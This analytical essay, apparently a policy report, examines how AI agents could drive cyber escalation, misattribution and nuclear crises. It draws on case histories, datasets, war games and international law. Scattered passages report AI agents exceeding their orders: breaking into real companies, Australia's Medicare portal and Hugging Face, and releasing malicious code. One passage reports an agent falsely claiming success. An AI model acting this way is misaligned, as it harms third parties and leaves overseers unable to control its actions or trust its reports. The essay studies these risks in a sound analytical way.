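Unlike a bomb, which does damage near where it hits, malicious code can travel along any connection, including ones the attacker doesn't know about. In June 2017 Russian hackers hid the NotPetya program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program copied itself from computer to computer and made their data unusable. Within hours it had spread beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at the American drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk, which put its loss at up to $300 million. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. Buchanan and Cunningham cite reports of more than $10 billion in total damage.

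Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli program, also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside its target but did almost no damage there. Its developers had used earlier spying to tailor it to the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, so it had nothing to attack on other machines and would not have worked against North Korean centrifuges either. It was also built to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) lists both Stuxnet and NotPetya as part of a two-decade trend of increasing aggression, but only NotPetya caused havoc around the world. The comparison suggests that damage depends more on how carefully code is designed than on whether it spreads.

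The worst case for unintended escalation would be a program written by A for B's supply depots that spreads into B's nuclear forces. B's officers would see malicious code from A in a nuclear network and could reasonably conclude that A had put it there deliberately. A would have trouble ruling out such a spread beforehand. As Acton explains, sophisticated code has to fit one particular network and becomes useless once the defenders find it, so the attacker can rarely test it on the real target. Simulations are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network. Physical separation doesn't solve the problem either, since Stuxnet is thought to have entered Natanz on a USB stick.

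An agent usually runs on its owner's computers and sends commands to the target one at a time, so unlike NotPetya, which spread by itself, it could check what each machine does before touching it. But an agent can still release code that spreads, as Mythos 5 did when 15 real systems ran its malicious package. An agent's limits are also harder to determine. Analysts could tell from Stuxnet's code that it was meant for a particular kind of installation, which is some evidence of what its creators did and did not intend. An agent that works with stolen passwords and ordinary commands leaves no such evidence. Its instructions are on a computer in the attacker's country, and even someone who read them might not be able to predict what the agent would have done next.

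### Defences that respond on their own

Defenders of electricity grids have good reason to automate, because they may have to isolate a hacked substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading, and no person can approve an action that quickly. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) reports that most current systems follow fixed rules, some newer ones adapt their response within narrow limits, and defences that choose freely among responses are still largely conceptual. Grid operators normally do not let software change the settings of safety equipment or operate physical switches without human approval.

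A defensive response could look like an attack. If country B's defence notices suspicious traffic from country A, it blocks or reroutes it. If the two countries share a grid or a data cable, A may lose a service it depends on as a result. A's staff see an outage that began in B during a crisis, but they don't see the traffic that triggered it. If A's own defence responds by cutting other links, the two defences are then reacting to each other. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai gave a similar warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report of September 2026. No publicly known conflict has started this way.

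The risk that a defensive operation will be misread depends largely on whether defenders stay within their own networks. Disconnecting one's own server harms nobody abroad unless they rely on it. Breaking into the attacker's computers to find out more is itself an intrusion, and is as ambiguous as any other. Human defenders have done this too. After the Russian break-ins of 1998 and 1999, the US government hacked into Russian computers to gather intelligence.

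Replacing fixed rules with an agent makes the defence less predictable. A rule-based system does the same thing every time, so a rival can learn its behaviour. An agent picks a response to suit the situation, so A might face a reaction that it has never seen and that B's own commanders did not expect. The agent still has only the powers that people gave it. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether it may disconnect a power station, and they can take as long as they need.

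### Could agents make misreading less likely?

Agents could also be safer than the people and programs they replace. A well-behaved agent might be more precise than NotPetya because it can inspect a machine before deciding whether to attack it. In 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

If agents are harder to detect than human hackers, B will find fewer intrusions and have fewer reasons for alarm, but it could become constantly suspicious. Acton argues that a state that doubts it could detect an attack might reasonably suspect one even without any sign of it.

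An agent should also be easier to recall than a self-copying program, because its owner can switch off the computers it runs on. But the owner has to notice in time that something is wrong, and in 2026 developers often found out weeks later. Switching off the agent also leaves behind any programs it has installed, and B cannot verify that A has switched it off.

Agents may help most on the defending side. Analysts need a long time to work out whether a piece of malicious code can only spy or can also destroy, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the attack on its systems. If such tools could give B a reliable answer in an hour instead of a week, they would remove some of the ambiguity behind the cybersecurity dilemma, although they could not show what A intended to do with its access.

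### A satellite ground network in a crisis

The separate dangers can combine. In one hypothetical case, a collision between warships of two nuclear-armed states, A and B, has killed sailors. B's early-warning satellites can detect both A's short-range conventional missiles and its long-range nuclear ones. A's navy wants to know how quickly B would notice a conventional missile launch, so A's intelligence service has told an AI agent to copy technical documents from a company that maintains B's satellite ground stations.

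The scenario is invented, but parts of the network follow American practice. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted US military instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. In the system the instruction describes, the same satellites and control station warn of both regional missile attacks and a nuclear attack on North America. A second ground site can take over from the first. Infrared satellites and ground radars check each other, and staff can pass reports by voice if the data links fail.

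| Time | What happens | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | A's agent enters the maintenance company's network | A's leaders forbid spying near missile-warning systems |
| Three days earlier | The agent finds an engineer's password and enters the ground network itself | B keeps the two networks apart, or the agent stops at the edge of its orders |
| 02:00 | B's automated defence sees the agent copying files and disconnects the main ground site | The defence blocks only the stolen account, or must ask a person first |
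| 02:01 | The backup site takes over, but the defence finds the same account in use there and disconnects it too | The backup has separate accounts and a different defence |
| 02:03 | The command centre loses satellite coverage of one region | The defence clearly reports that it caused the outage |
| 02:10 | Officers tell B's leader that A has broken into the warning network and that part of it is down | Someone who knows the network explains why, or engineers restore the link |
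| 02:15 | The leader asks whether A is about to attack | Radars show no missiles, and A gives a believable explanation |
| 02:30 | The leader orders mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | The leader trusts that enough weapons would survive an attack, and waits |
| 03:30 | A sees the missiles moving and raises its own alert | A's leader treats the move as a precaution and tells B so |

The chain of events has to get past nine points where it could stop. With an even chance of getting past each one, it would reach the end about once in 500 times, and with an 80% chance, about 13% of the time. Both figures treat the points as independent, but a crisis can make several of them less likely to stop the chain. The collision may have led B to make its automated defence stricter, and it will also make B's officers less inclined to believe A. Some checks are even meant to be relaxed. Under the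 instruction that Hayes analyses, operators of the regional warning system must normally take two separate actions to send out a missile report, but in a crisis a site commander may reduce this to one.

The officers are right at 02:10 that A broke into the network and that part of it is down. The leader will naturally assume that A caused the outage, but B's own software did. The question at 02:15 is therefore about a blinding attack that never took place.

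B's leader has lost satellite warning but still has radar. Satellites can detect a missile soon after launch, but radar can't detect it until it rises above the horizon, so the leader would have fewer minutes' notice of an attack and only one kind of sensor to confirm it. The experts in The Jerusalem Post's report warn that a government might have only minutes to decide in a case like this, which is true if its leader believes that missiles may already be on their way. But losing satellite data does not in itself create a deadline, unlike the false display of June 1980, which showed missiles arriving. B can therefore wait for the engineers, unless it plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering such a plan.

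A call from B to A might not help. A's officials would check their orders and truthfully say that they had never told anyone to enter B's warning network, but B's officers would have records showing that A's agent had been there. A could resolve the contradiction only by admitting that it was spying on the maintenance company and had lost control of its agent.

B's leader would be very unlikely to launch nuclear weapons when no missile or explosion has been detected. Sending the mobile missiles out of their bases would be easier to justify, because it protects them and harms nobody. But A's leaders can see the launchers on the road, and they don't know that B has lost its satellite coverage. By 03:30 B's engineers may have reconnected the ground station, while A's generals are asking why B is preparing its nuclear forces over a collision at sea.

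## Why have cyber operations rarely led to war, and does that hold for agents?

The satellite scenario is hypothetical, and real cyber conflict has been much calmer. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, knew of no case up to 2020 of a state answering another state's cyberattack with armed force. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, has written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that most experts assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory until war games, statistics and surveys recently began to change their minds. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran some of the experiments, partly blames bad analogies for the earlier assumption. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), she says that comparisons with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 may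 have led people to focus on worst cases or on events unlikely to happen at all.

### Most operations get no reply

The main statistical evidence is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and other researchers compiled from public sources. It covers operations between pairs of rival states, and one entry may include thousands of separate break-ins. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Targets responded in cyberspace within a year to 89 of them, about 33%. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the others were American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into US networks. Responses usually matched the severity of the original operation and rarely exceeded it.

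A later version of the dataset runs to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* lists 433 incidents, while Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*, list 429. About 61% were espionage and 28% were simple disruption, such as knocking a website offline. Only about 11% were attempts to damage or destroy something. The researchers rated each incident from one, for probing, to ten, for mass death caused directly by hacking, and none scored above six.

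So the record shows how governments react to the attacks their rivals have dared to make, but it includes none of the kind most likely to start a war. Moderately severe incidents are also becoming more common. The new version has 115 incidents at level four, 117% more than the previous version, while the total number of incidents grew by 63%. Some of that increase may come from better searching.

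Secret retaliation is harder to account for. Healey and Jervis point out that very few officials know both which attacks their country has suffered and which it has carried out. A cyberattack that looks unprovoked in the data may be a reply to one that never became public. The dataset also leaves out attacks by criminals and other non-state actors, so it would not include a company's test agent breaking into a government website.

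Even the stronger reactions have stopped well short of war. After a destructive Iranian cyberattack in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's collective-defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

### Would people want revenge?

Public opinion may help hold governments back. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, had almost 1,100 Americans read about an attack on critical infrastructure, varying the damage and whether the attackers used hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons. In early results on Good Authority, a political science website, they reported that when the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported retaliating with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. They published the full study in 2019 and argued that there is a "firebreak" between hacking and physical force.

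The 13-point difference is notable because the number of deaths was the same. But 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and a leader who wanted to retaliate could use it. The respondents were also imagining something that had never happened. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of secrecy and retaliation, notes that the reason for the difference is unclear, because cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects.

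Respondents in other experiments were also cautious, within limits. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes one in which 52% of 800 online respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic measures, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans support responding to a cyberattack in kind but become willing to go further as economic damage and deaths increase.

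Healey and Jervis conclude that the firebreak may also encourage attacks. If Americans are slow to retaliate for a cyberattack, even a deadly one, an adversary may decide that it can get away with launching one.

### War games about hacking nuclear command

Nobody has comparable data on attacks against the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer therefore ran a war game for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues including the US Naval War College and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and claims a border region. In the more severe one, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

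The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command and stop it from launching. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to the team.

| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (milder scenario) | Used the exploit (severe scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (severe scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
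| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

The vulnerable teams mostly held back from using nuclear weapons, although many strategists had expected vulnerable states to use them early. In the milder scenario, about 60% of players in the vulnerability-only group said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and no team cited fear of being hacked in its written plan as a reason for using them.

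Confidence was more dangerous. In the severe scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking its nuclear command. More than 30% of the teams that had not been told they had an exploit still included one in their plans. An agent that falsely reported success, as Claude sometimes did in 2025, could give a leader the same confidence.

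The differences in nuclear use rest on very few cases, since only 9% of the severe games, about ten teams at most, involved nuclear weapons. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would change behaviour. Teams had no live opponent, and they only read that a system was vulnerable, which is different from watching it fail during a crisis. The results therefore weaken the case that fear of hacking leads to a nuclear first strike, but they are less informative about a sudden loss of satellite warning.

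Many vulnerable teams also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful cyberattack on nuclear command, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Under such an order, an agent that entered the wrong network could set off a nuclear launch without a political leader deciding on it at the time.

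### Why governments have held back

The simplest explanation for the restraint is that most cyberattacks do limited harm. They usually kill nobody, and engineers can often restore what the hackers disabled. Cyberattacks are also a poor way to force an opponent to give in. Valeriano and Jensen found that only 4% of operations produced even a temporary political concession, and in those cases the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats. The victim may therefore see little to gain from retaliating with a cyberattack of its own.

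Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (2023) that secrecy also gives governments room to avoid escalation. If the public doesn't know about an intrusion, leaders face less pressure to retaliate, and the attacker can deny involvement without having to back down in public.

Serious attacks take a long time to prepare, so a state may also have no suitable one ready when a crisis begins. An attack can reveal the weakness that gave the state access, which the victim can then fix. The Lonergans add that access is often more valuable for spying, which makes governments reluctant to risk losing it by attacking.

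Hacking can also take the place of force. In June 2019, after attacks on oil tankers, Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let the military disrupt Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond with violence. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of attacks temporarily overloaded the websites of Turkish banks and government bodies, which did Turkey much less harm than a missile strike would have. But leaders don't always trust this option. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Trump told an adviser who favoured such operations that he and his cyber "are going to get me in a war".

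The Lonergans make an exception for entangled nuclear and conventional forces, where they think a cyber operation could cause inadvertent escalation under narrow conditions.

### Calm times and crises

Healey and Jervis accept these explanations for ordinary times, or when both sides badly want to limit a conflict. But they object that nearly all the evidence comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding war with each other anyway. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* likewise points out that the hardest case is untested, because no two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis.

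Healey and Jervis expect an "escalation inversion" in a severe crisis. If war seems likely, a state has a reason to hack first, while it still has surprise and before the defenders find its way in. The other side knows this, which revives Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, called the incentives to begin a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". Features such as a low death toll make hacking a safe outlet in calm times, but they also make it tempting early in a crisis.

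Healey and Jervis also describe slower ways this could happen. Rivals may hack each other more and more aggressively until one incident causes a crisis. The central US military cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and 6,200 in 2018, and other countries set up their own. Frequent crises could also make governments willing to use weapons they had been holding back. They admit that growing dependence on computers might explain much of this trend, although they doubt it.

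The strategist Lawrence Freedman is sceptical about surprise attacks, asking how the first blow would lead to a lasting political gain when the victim would probably respond. Healey and Jervis answer that it hardly matters whether a surprise cyberattack would work, as long as leaders believe it would. They also compare cyber weapons to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, though the comparison is weaker if Trachtenberg is right about that crisis.

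The war games give them some support. Mutual vulnerability restrained teams in the milder scenario but not in the severe one, in which an invasion had begun. Teams that were themselves vulnerable used the exploit about half as often as other teams in the milder scenario, and slightly more often in the severe one.

### The wars with Iran

In two recent wars, governments used cyber operations alongside military force once they had decided to fight. Israel opened the war of June 2025 with massive air strikes on Iran, and *Digital frontlines* (Khorrami, 2025) describes a quieter battle in cyberspace alongside them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that the US cyber and space commands were among the "first movers" and had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber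 Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026).

The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, judges that Israel's access to Tehran's traffic cameras was probably the most useful cyber operation of the war. The cameras let Israel follow Iranian commanders and study the security around the compound of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the strikes. The attackers also disabled phone towers near important government buildings. Someone used a popular prayer app to try to turn Iranians against the regime, apparently without much effect.

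Nothing public suggests that a cyber operation caused either war. Israeli and American leaders chose to attack, and hacking helped them do it. This supports the sceptics, but it limits one of their explanations, that hacking substitutes for force. In June 2019 hacking replaced an air strike on Iran, while in 2026 it helped prepare one. Healey and Jervis had predicted that cyber operations would come early in a war. Only the leaders' private discussions would show whether confidence in those operations also made them more willing to fight, as the exploit did in the war games.

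Iran's response was less dramatic than some had expected. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* forecast a new phase of cyber escalation, because Iran could not match its opponents' conventional forces. Security firms quoted in Briefly's *Iran Cyber Front* saw activists step up their attacks while the state's own hackers stayed notably quiet. Cyble's *Iran Israel US Cyber Warfare Analysis 25 26* reports Iranian retaliation against American and Israeli infrastructure, and says that pro-Iranian groups were still targeting energy, water and healthcare after the provisional ceasefire of 7 April. Cyble sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the threat. If its account is right, the hacking continued after the bombing stopped, which fits the idea that governments treat the two as different kinds of conflict.

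Israel also bombed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters, but it did so during a war that had already begun, so the bombing shows little about whether hacking alone would provoke such an attack.

All these judgements are provisional. According to the editor's note to Williams's *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (2026), the cyber side is one of the hardest parts of the war to observe from outside. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether hacking is mainly useful for the opening strike or can also help sustain its effects.

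The war may nevertheless change how governments interpret later intrusions. Officials who find a foreign intelligence service in their city's cameras or phone network now know that such access once preceded an attack that killed a country's leader. That makes it harder to dismiss the intrusion as ordinary spying, even when it is.

### Which restraints depend on people?

Slow preparation is the restraint that agents threaten most, because preparing an attack depends directly on scarce experts. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Jon Bateman's study of Russian hacking in Ukraine. Russian operations became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the hackers used up the resources they had prepared. Agents could do the work of an organisation of skilled hackers, so a leader in a crisis would be more likely to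 have an attack ready.

If agents can quickly find new ways into a network, a state has less reason to attack first, before defenders discover the access it already has. But it also has less reason to save that access for spying, so it might launch cyberattacks more readily.

Agents affect only some of the reasons that cyber attacks do limited damage. Many attacks do little lasting harm because the victim has backups or can run equipment by hand, which is true whether the attacker is a person or an agent. Others stay small because the attackers lack staff or because officials want them small. In 2012, an Obama administration directive had several agencies vet offensive cyber operations to keep their effects limited and nonlethal. Trump gave the military more freedom in 2018. Officials could not vet every step taken by hundreds of agents, but they could still put some targets off limits.

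Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think human control partly explains why decades of hacking between rivals rarely led to serious escalation. People calibrated the operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. The researchers don't expect agents to change governments' basic reasons for avoiding escalation, but they expect more frequent attacks on military systems, by tools whose failures people understand less well. The 2026 incidents support the concern about control, since developers often noticed too late to stop their agents.

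NotPetya fits this argument poorly. Human hackers released it without containing it, so careful control cannot have prevented escalation. The victims' governments chose to respond to the damage by means other than war.

An operation can stay secret without experts, but only if few people notice it. One quiet intrusion is easy to ignore. If agents broke into every bank in a country in the same week, too many victims would know for it to stay secret, and some would publish what they found, as Hugging Face did.

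Whether leaders can substitute hacking for force depends on how well they can predict what it will do. Trump could prefer it to air strikes in 2019 because he expected it to kill nobody. An agent that might end up in a hospital's network is a riskier substitute. A leader who understood this might reject it, but one who didn't might choose it as the cautious option and cause the deaths he was trying to avoid.

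The best argument against these worries is that the target still decides how to respond. A government can leave an attack by an agent unanswered, just as it can with one by human hackers, and Valeriano and Jensen's figures suggest that governments usually do. The replies of 2000 to 2016 also show how much the length of an exchange depends on this choice. If each operation has a 33% chance of drawing one reply, and each reply has the same chance of drawing another, the average chain contains about 1.5 operations. If automated defences reply 90% of the time, the average rises to ten.

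Choosing to absorb an attack gets harder as damage and deaths rise, as Leal and Musgrave's respondents showed. Making that choice also takes time, which a government gives up if it programs its software to retaliate immediately.

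## What happens when nobody knows who is behind an operation?

A government deciding whether to respond to an attack also has to decide who was behind it. This is called attribution, and it requires investigators to find out which machine the attack came from, who was using it, and who gave them the order. They can get one of these right and still get the next one wrong. AI agents make attribution harder because sometimes nobody ordered the attack.

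### The machine, the people and the orders

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for a possible attack on Iraq over weapons inspections, hackers broke into at least 11 American military computer systems. The systems were unclassified, but some held logistics data the armed forces needed to deploy troops, according to the National Security Archive. Investigators traced the intrusions to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to all its field offices, noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns in the Defense Department. After three weeks, investigators identified the hackers as two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

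The hackers had used the machine that the investigators found, but only as a relay. The route and the timing were enough to make Iraq a suspect, though nothing in the Archive's account suggests that the teenagers were trying to frame it.

The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted misleading evidence on purpose. On 9 February 2018, this destructive program disabled thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in South Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports that within days researchers found features they had previously linked to groups in China, Russia and North Korea. The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Accusing North Korea was a sensitive matter in South Korea because the two countries are technically still at war.

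Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky showed on its research blog, Securelist, that this clue was forged. Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a hidden list of the tools used. The list in the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files was identical to the one in an earlier Lazarus program. But it named an old version of Microsoft's software, while the eraser contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Someone had copied the list from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found another copy of the eraser in which the attackers had forgotten to fake the list. The attackers seem to have built that copy in a hurry after the attack.

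Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* adds that the researchers re-examined the clue because the motive and other details had not fitted Lazarus. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* criticizes many analysts for quickly blaming particular groups on weak evidence. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other operations (U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020)). The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that the prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag". The charges have not gone to trial.

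The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 was easier to trace. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the company shut down its whole 5,500-mile fuel pipeline for the first time. Within days, the FBI blamed a gang called DarkSide, The Record reported. DarkSide rented its ransomware to other criminals, so the code alone could identify DarkSide as the supplier without showing who had broken in. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), Biden said he did not believe the Russian government was involved but had strong reason to believe the criminals lived in Russia.

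Washington still had to decide how to respond after establishing that Moscow had given no orders, because a government can let criminals work without directing them. Biden wanted an international standard under which governments act against criminals they know are operating from their territory. He told a reporter that he was not ruling out retaliatory cyberattacks to shut the gang down. Such an attack could have meant the United States breaking into computers in Russia over a crime for which it did not blame the Russian state.

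AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible for an operation. One company may have trained the model, another may be running it, and someone else may have written its instructions. If hackers working for two governments use the same model, their intrusions may look alike, which makes a group's usual habits less useful as evidence. But a company that hosts a model has records that no victim has. Anthropic used its records to attribute the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese group. Hackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such records with anyone else.

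Sometimes nobody ordered the intrusion, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators who assume that someone must have wanted an intrusion to happen could easily blame the wrong person.

### Proxies, volunteers and companies

Governments often fight through proxies, groups they support but do not fully command. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out that no Cold War proxy war became a direct war between great powers, but they attribute this to successful crisis management, not to low risk. It helped that a patron could disown something its proxy had done, and the rival could accept the excuse if it wanted to avoid a fight. Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to leave less room for this, although they rate the proxy route as only "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of great-power war.

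AI agents might also give a government a stronger excuse for an attack, because after the incidents of 2026 its claim that an agent exceeded its orders is more believable than it would have been a year earlier. But a government that ordered the attack can now make the same claim, so rivals may soon stop believing it.

Volunteers make the line between private and state action harder to draw. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteer hackers, and within weeks the IT Army of Ukraine had about 300,000 subscribers on Telegram. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes how administrators posted targets two or three times a week, including Russian banks, pharmacies and food delivery services, and volunteers flooded them with traffic. It also describes an in-house team with likely links to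 Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. Pro-Russian groups such as KillNet and NoName057(16) ran similar campaigns against Ukraine and Western countries. Activists also took part in the 2026 war with Iran.

Most volunteers could only carry out crude attacks, such as knocking a website offline for a while. Agents would let them attempt intrusions. Saito and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an agent written in 91 lines of code exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws after reading their public descriptions, and models have improved a lot since. A state that encouraged volunteers to annoy its enemy could then find that one of them had broken into the network of a hospital or a missile factory.

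Companies with no interest in a conflict can now become involved, as OpenAI did when its agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI explained what had happened before Australia was looking for a culprit. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might have found an American company's agent first and heard the explanation much later, and they would have had good reason to doubt it.

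### When is a private act also a state's act?

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the standard legal test in its articles on state responsibility for wrongful acts. Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons counts as an act of the state if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

A central issue in Nicaragua's case against the United States was how much control this takes. The United States had financed and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped plan their operations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To make it responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations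 in which they took place, and the contras' general dependence on American money was not enough to show this.

In the Tadić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control". A state meets this test if it helps plan and supervise a group's military operations, in addition to financing and equipping the group. But the tribunal was deciding whether a conflict counted as international for a criminal trial. The International Court of Justice has kept the stricter test for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's actions.

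These rules concern people and organisations, so a court would probably treat an AI agent as equipment. The result would then depend heavily on who was using it.

| Who runs the agent | If it strays into a foreign network |
|---|---|
| The state's own army or intelligence service | The state is responsible, even if the agent went beyond its orders |
| A contractor or volunteers carrying out an operation for the state | The state is responsible for the operation it directed, but can argue that the stray step was not part of it |
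| A company or activist acting independently | It is not the state's act, unless the state later adopts it as its own |
| Nobody, because the agent pays for its own computers | No person or organisation connects it to a state |

Under Article 7, a state answers for what officials in its own services do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. A state might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, but that defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. Since 2026, no intelligence service can easily claim to be surprised when an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

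Responsibility is difficult to assign when a state acts through a contractor. Suppose an officer hires a company to map a foreign port's cargo system, and the company's agent moves on to the port's power supply. According to the commission's commentary, a state is responsible for conduct that was an integral part of an operation it directed, but not for conduct that was only incidental to the operation and escaped its control. The state would argue that the move to the power supply was incidental and escaped its control. The port's government could reply that the agent was supposed to choose its own next steps, so the state that directed the operation also directed those steps. The commission wrote for human contractors, and either reading is defensible. Until courts or governments settle the matter, a state has some legal incentive to use contractors for its riskiest agents.

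Nobody in the US government directed OpenAI's agent to the Medicare portal, so under Article 8 the intrusion was not an act of the United States. A state can still breach its own obligations by failing to act, and Biden wanted Moscow to accept a similar argument in 2021. That argument is much weaker if the state did not know about the agent.

A separate body of law governs whether an enemy may attack the volunteers. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which means their act must cause the harm in one step or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Saito and colleagues argue that someone who gives an autonomous system a broad goal and leaves it to run meets neither test, because the system makes all the later decisions. If so, that person would remain a protected civilian, like a weapons researcher, even if the agent went on to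 disable an air-defence network. The opposing army might disagree and kill the volunteer in a strike that it considered lawful and the other side considered an attack on a civilian.

Saito and colleagues think the most important fact is how much of the operation the person decided at the start. They find that existing AI governance tools do not record this. Knowing it would also help investigators work out whose orders an agent was following.

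In a crisis, what leaders believe matters more than the legal test. A government that finds volunteer hackers favoured by its rival in its power grid will not wait for proof that the rival had effective control of the operation. The high legal standard makes retaliation harder to justify, and a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself. But it also protects states that are careful to give no explicit orders.

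### How a third party could start a war

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such "catalytic" war occurred, and the political scientist James Johnson notes in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that many people considered the idea unworkable. The theory requires a third party to act without being caught, the victim to blame its rival, the rival to be unable to disprove the accusation, and the victim to respond before it learns the truth. Johnson argues that AI makes the whole sequence more plausible.

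In the Cold War version of catalytic nuclear war, the third party needed a nuclear weapon. Johnson argues that it now needs only to influence what two nuclear powers believe about each other. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he concedes that an attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to lower that barrier. He also describes a "double-sided" version, in which the third party attacks both states and each concludes that the other was responsible.

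Besides having the ability, the third party must expect to gain from a nuclear war, which would be a disaster for most of the world, and be confident that neither victim will ever find out who was responsible. Few governments or movements meet that description. A third party that wanted only a crisis, for example to make a powerful ally come to its aid, would have a more sensible plan, but it could still cause a war by mistake.

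Whether the victim blames its rival depends partly on what it already suspects. Suppose hackers in country A leave a certain coding habit in 30% of their operations, and an outsider would copy it only 3% of the time. If analysts in country B, the victim, put the chance that A was responsible at 20% before finding the habit, they should now put it at 71%. In a crisis they might have started at 60%, and the same clue should raise their estimate to 94%. But if outsiders who want to frame A also copy the habit 30% of the time, the clue shouldn't change either starting estimate. Since Olympic Destroyer, careful analysts have had a reason to give such clues less weight. In a crisis, leaders can become convinced of A's guilt with almost no clues, as nearly happened with Iraq in 1998 because of the timing.

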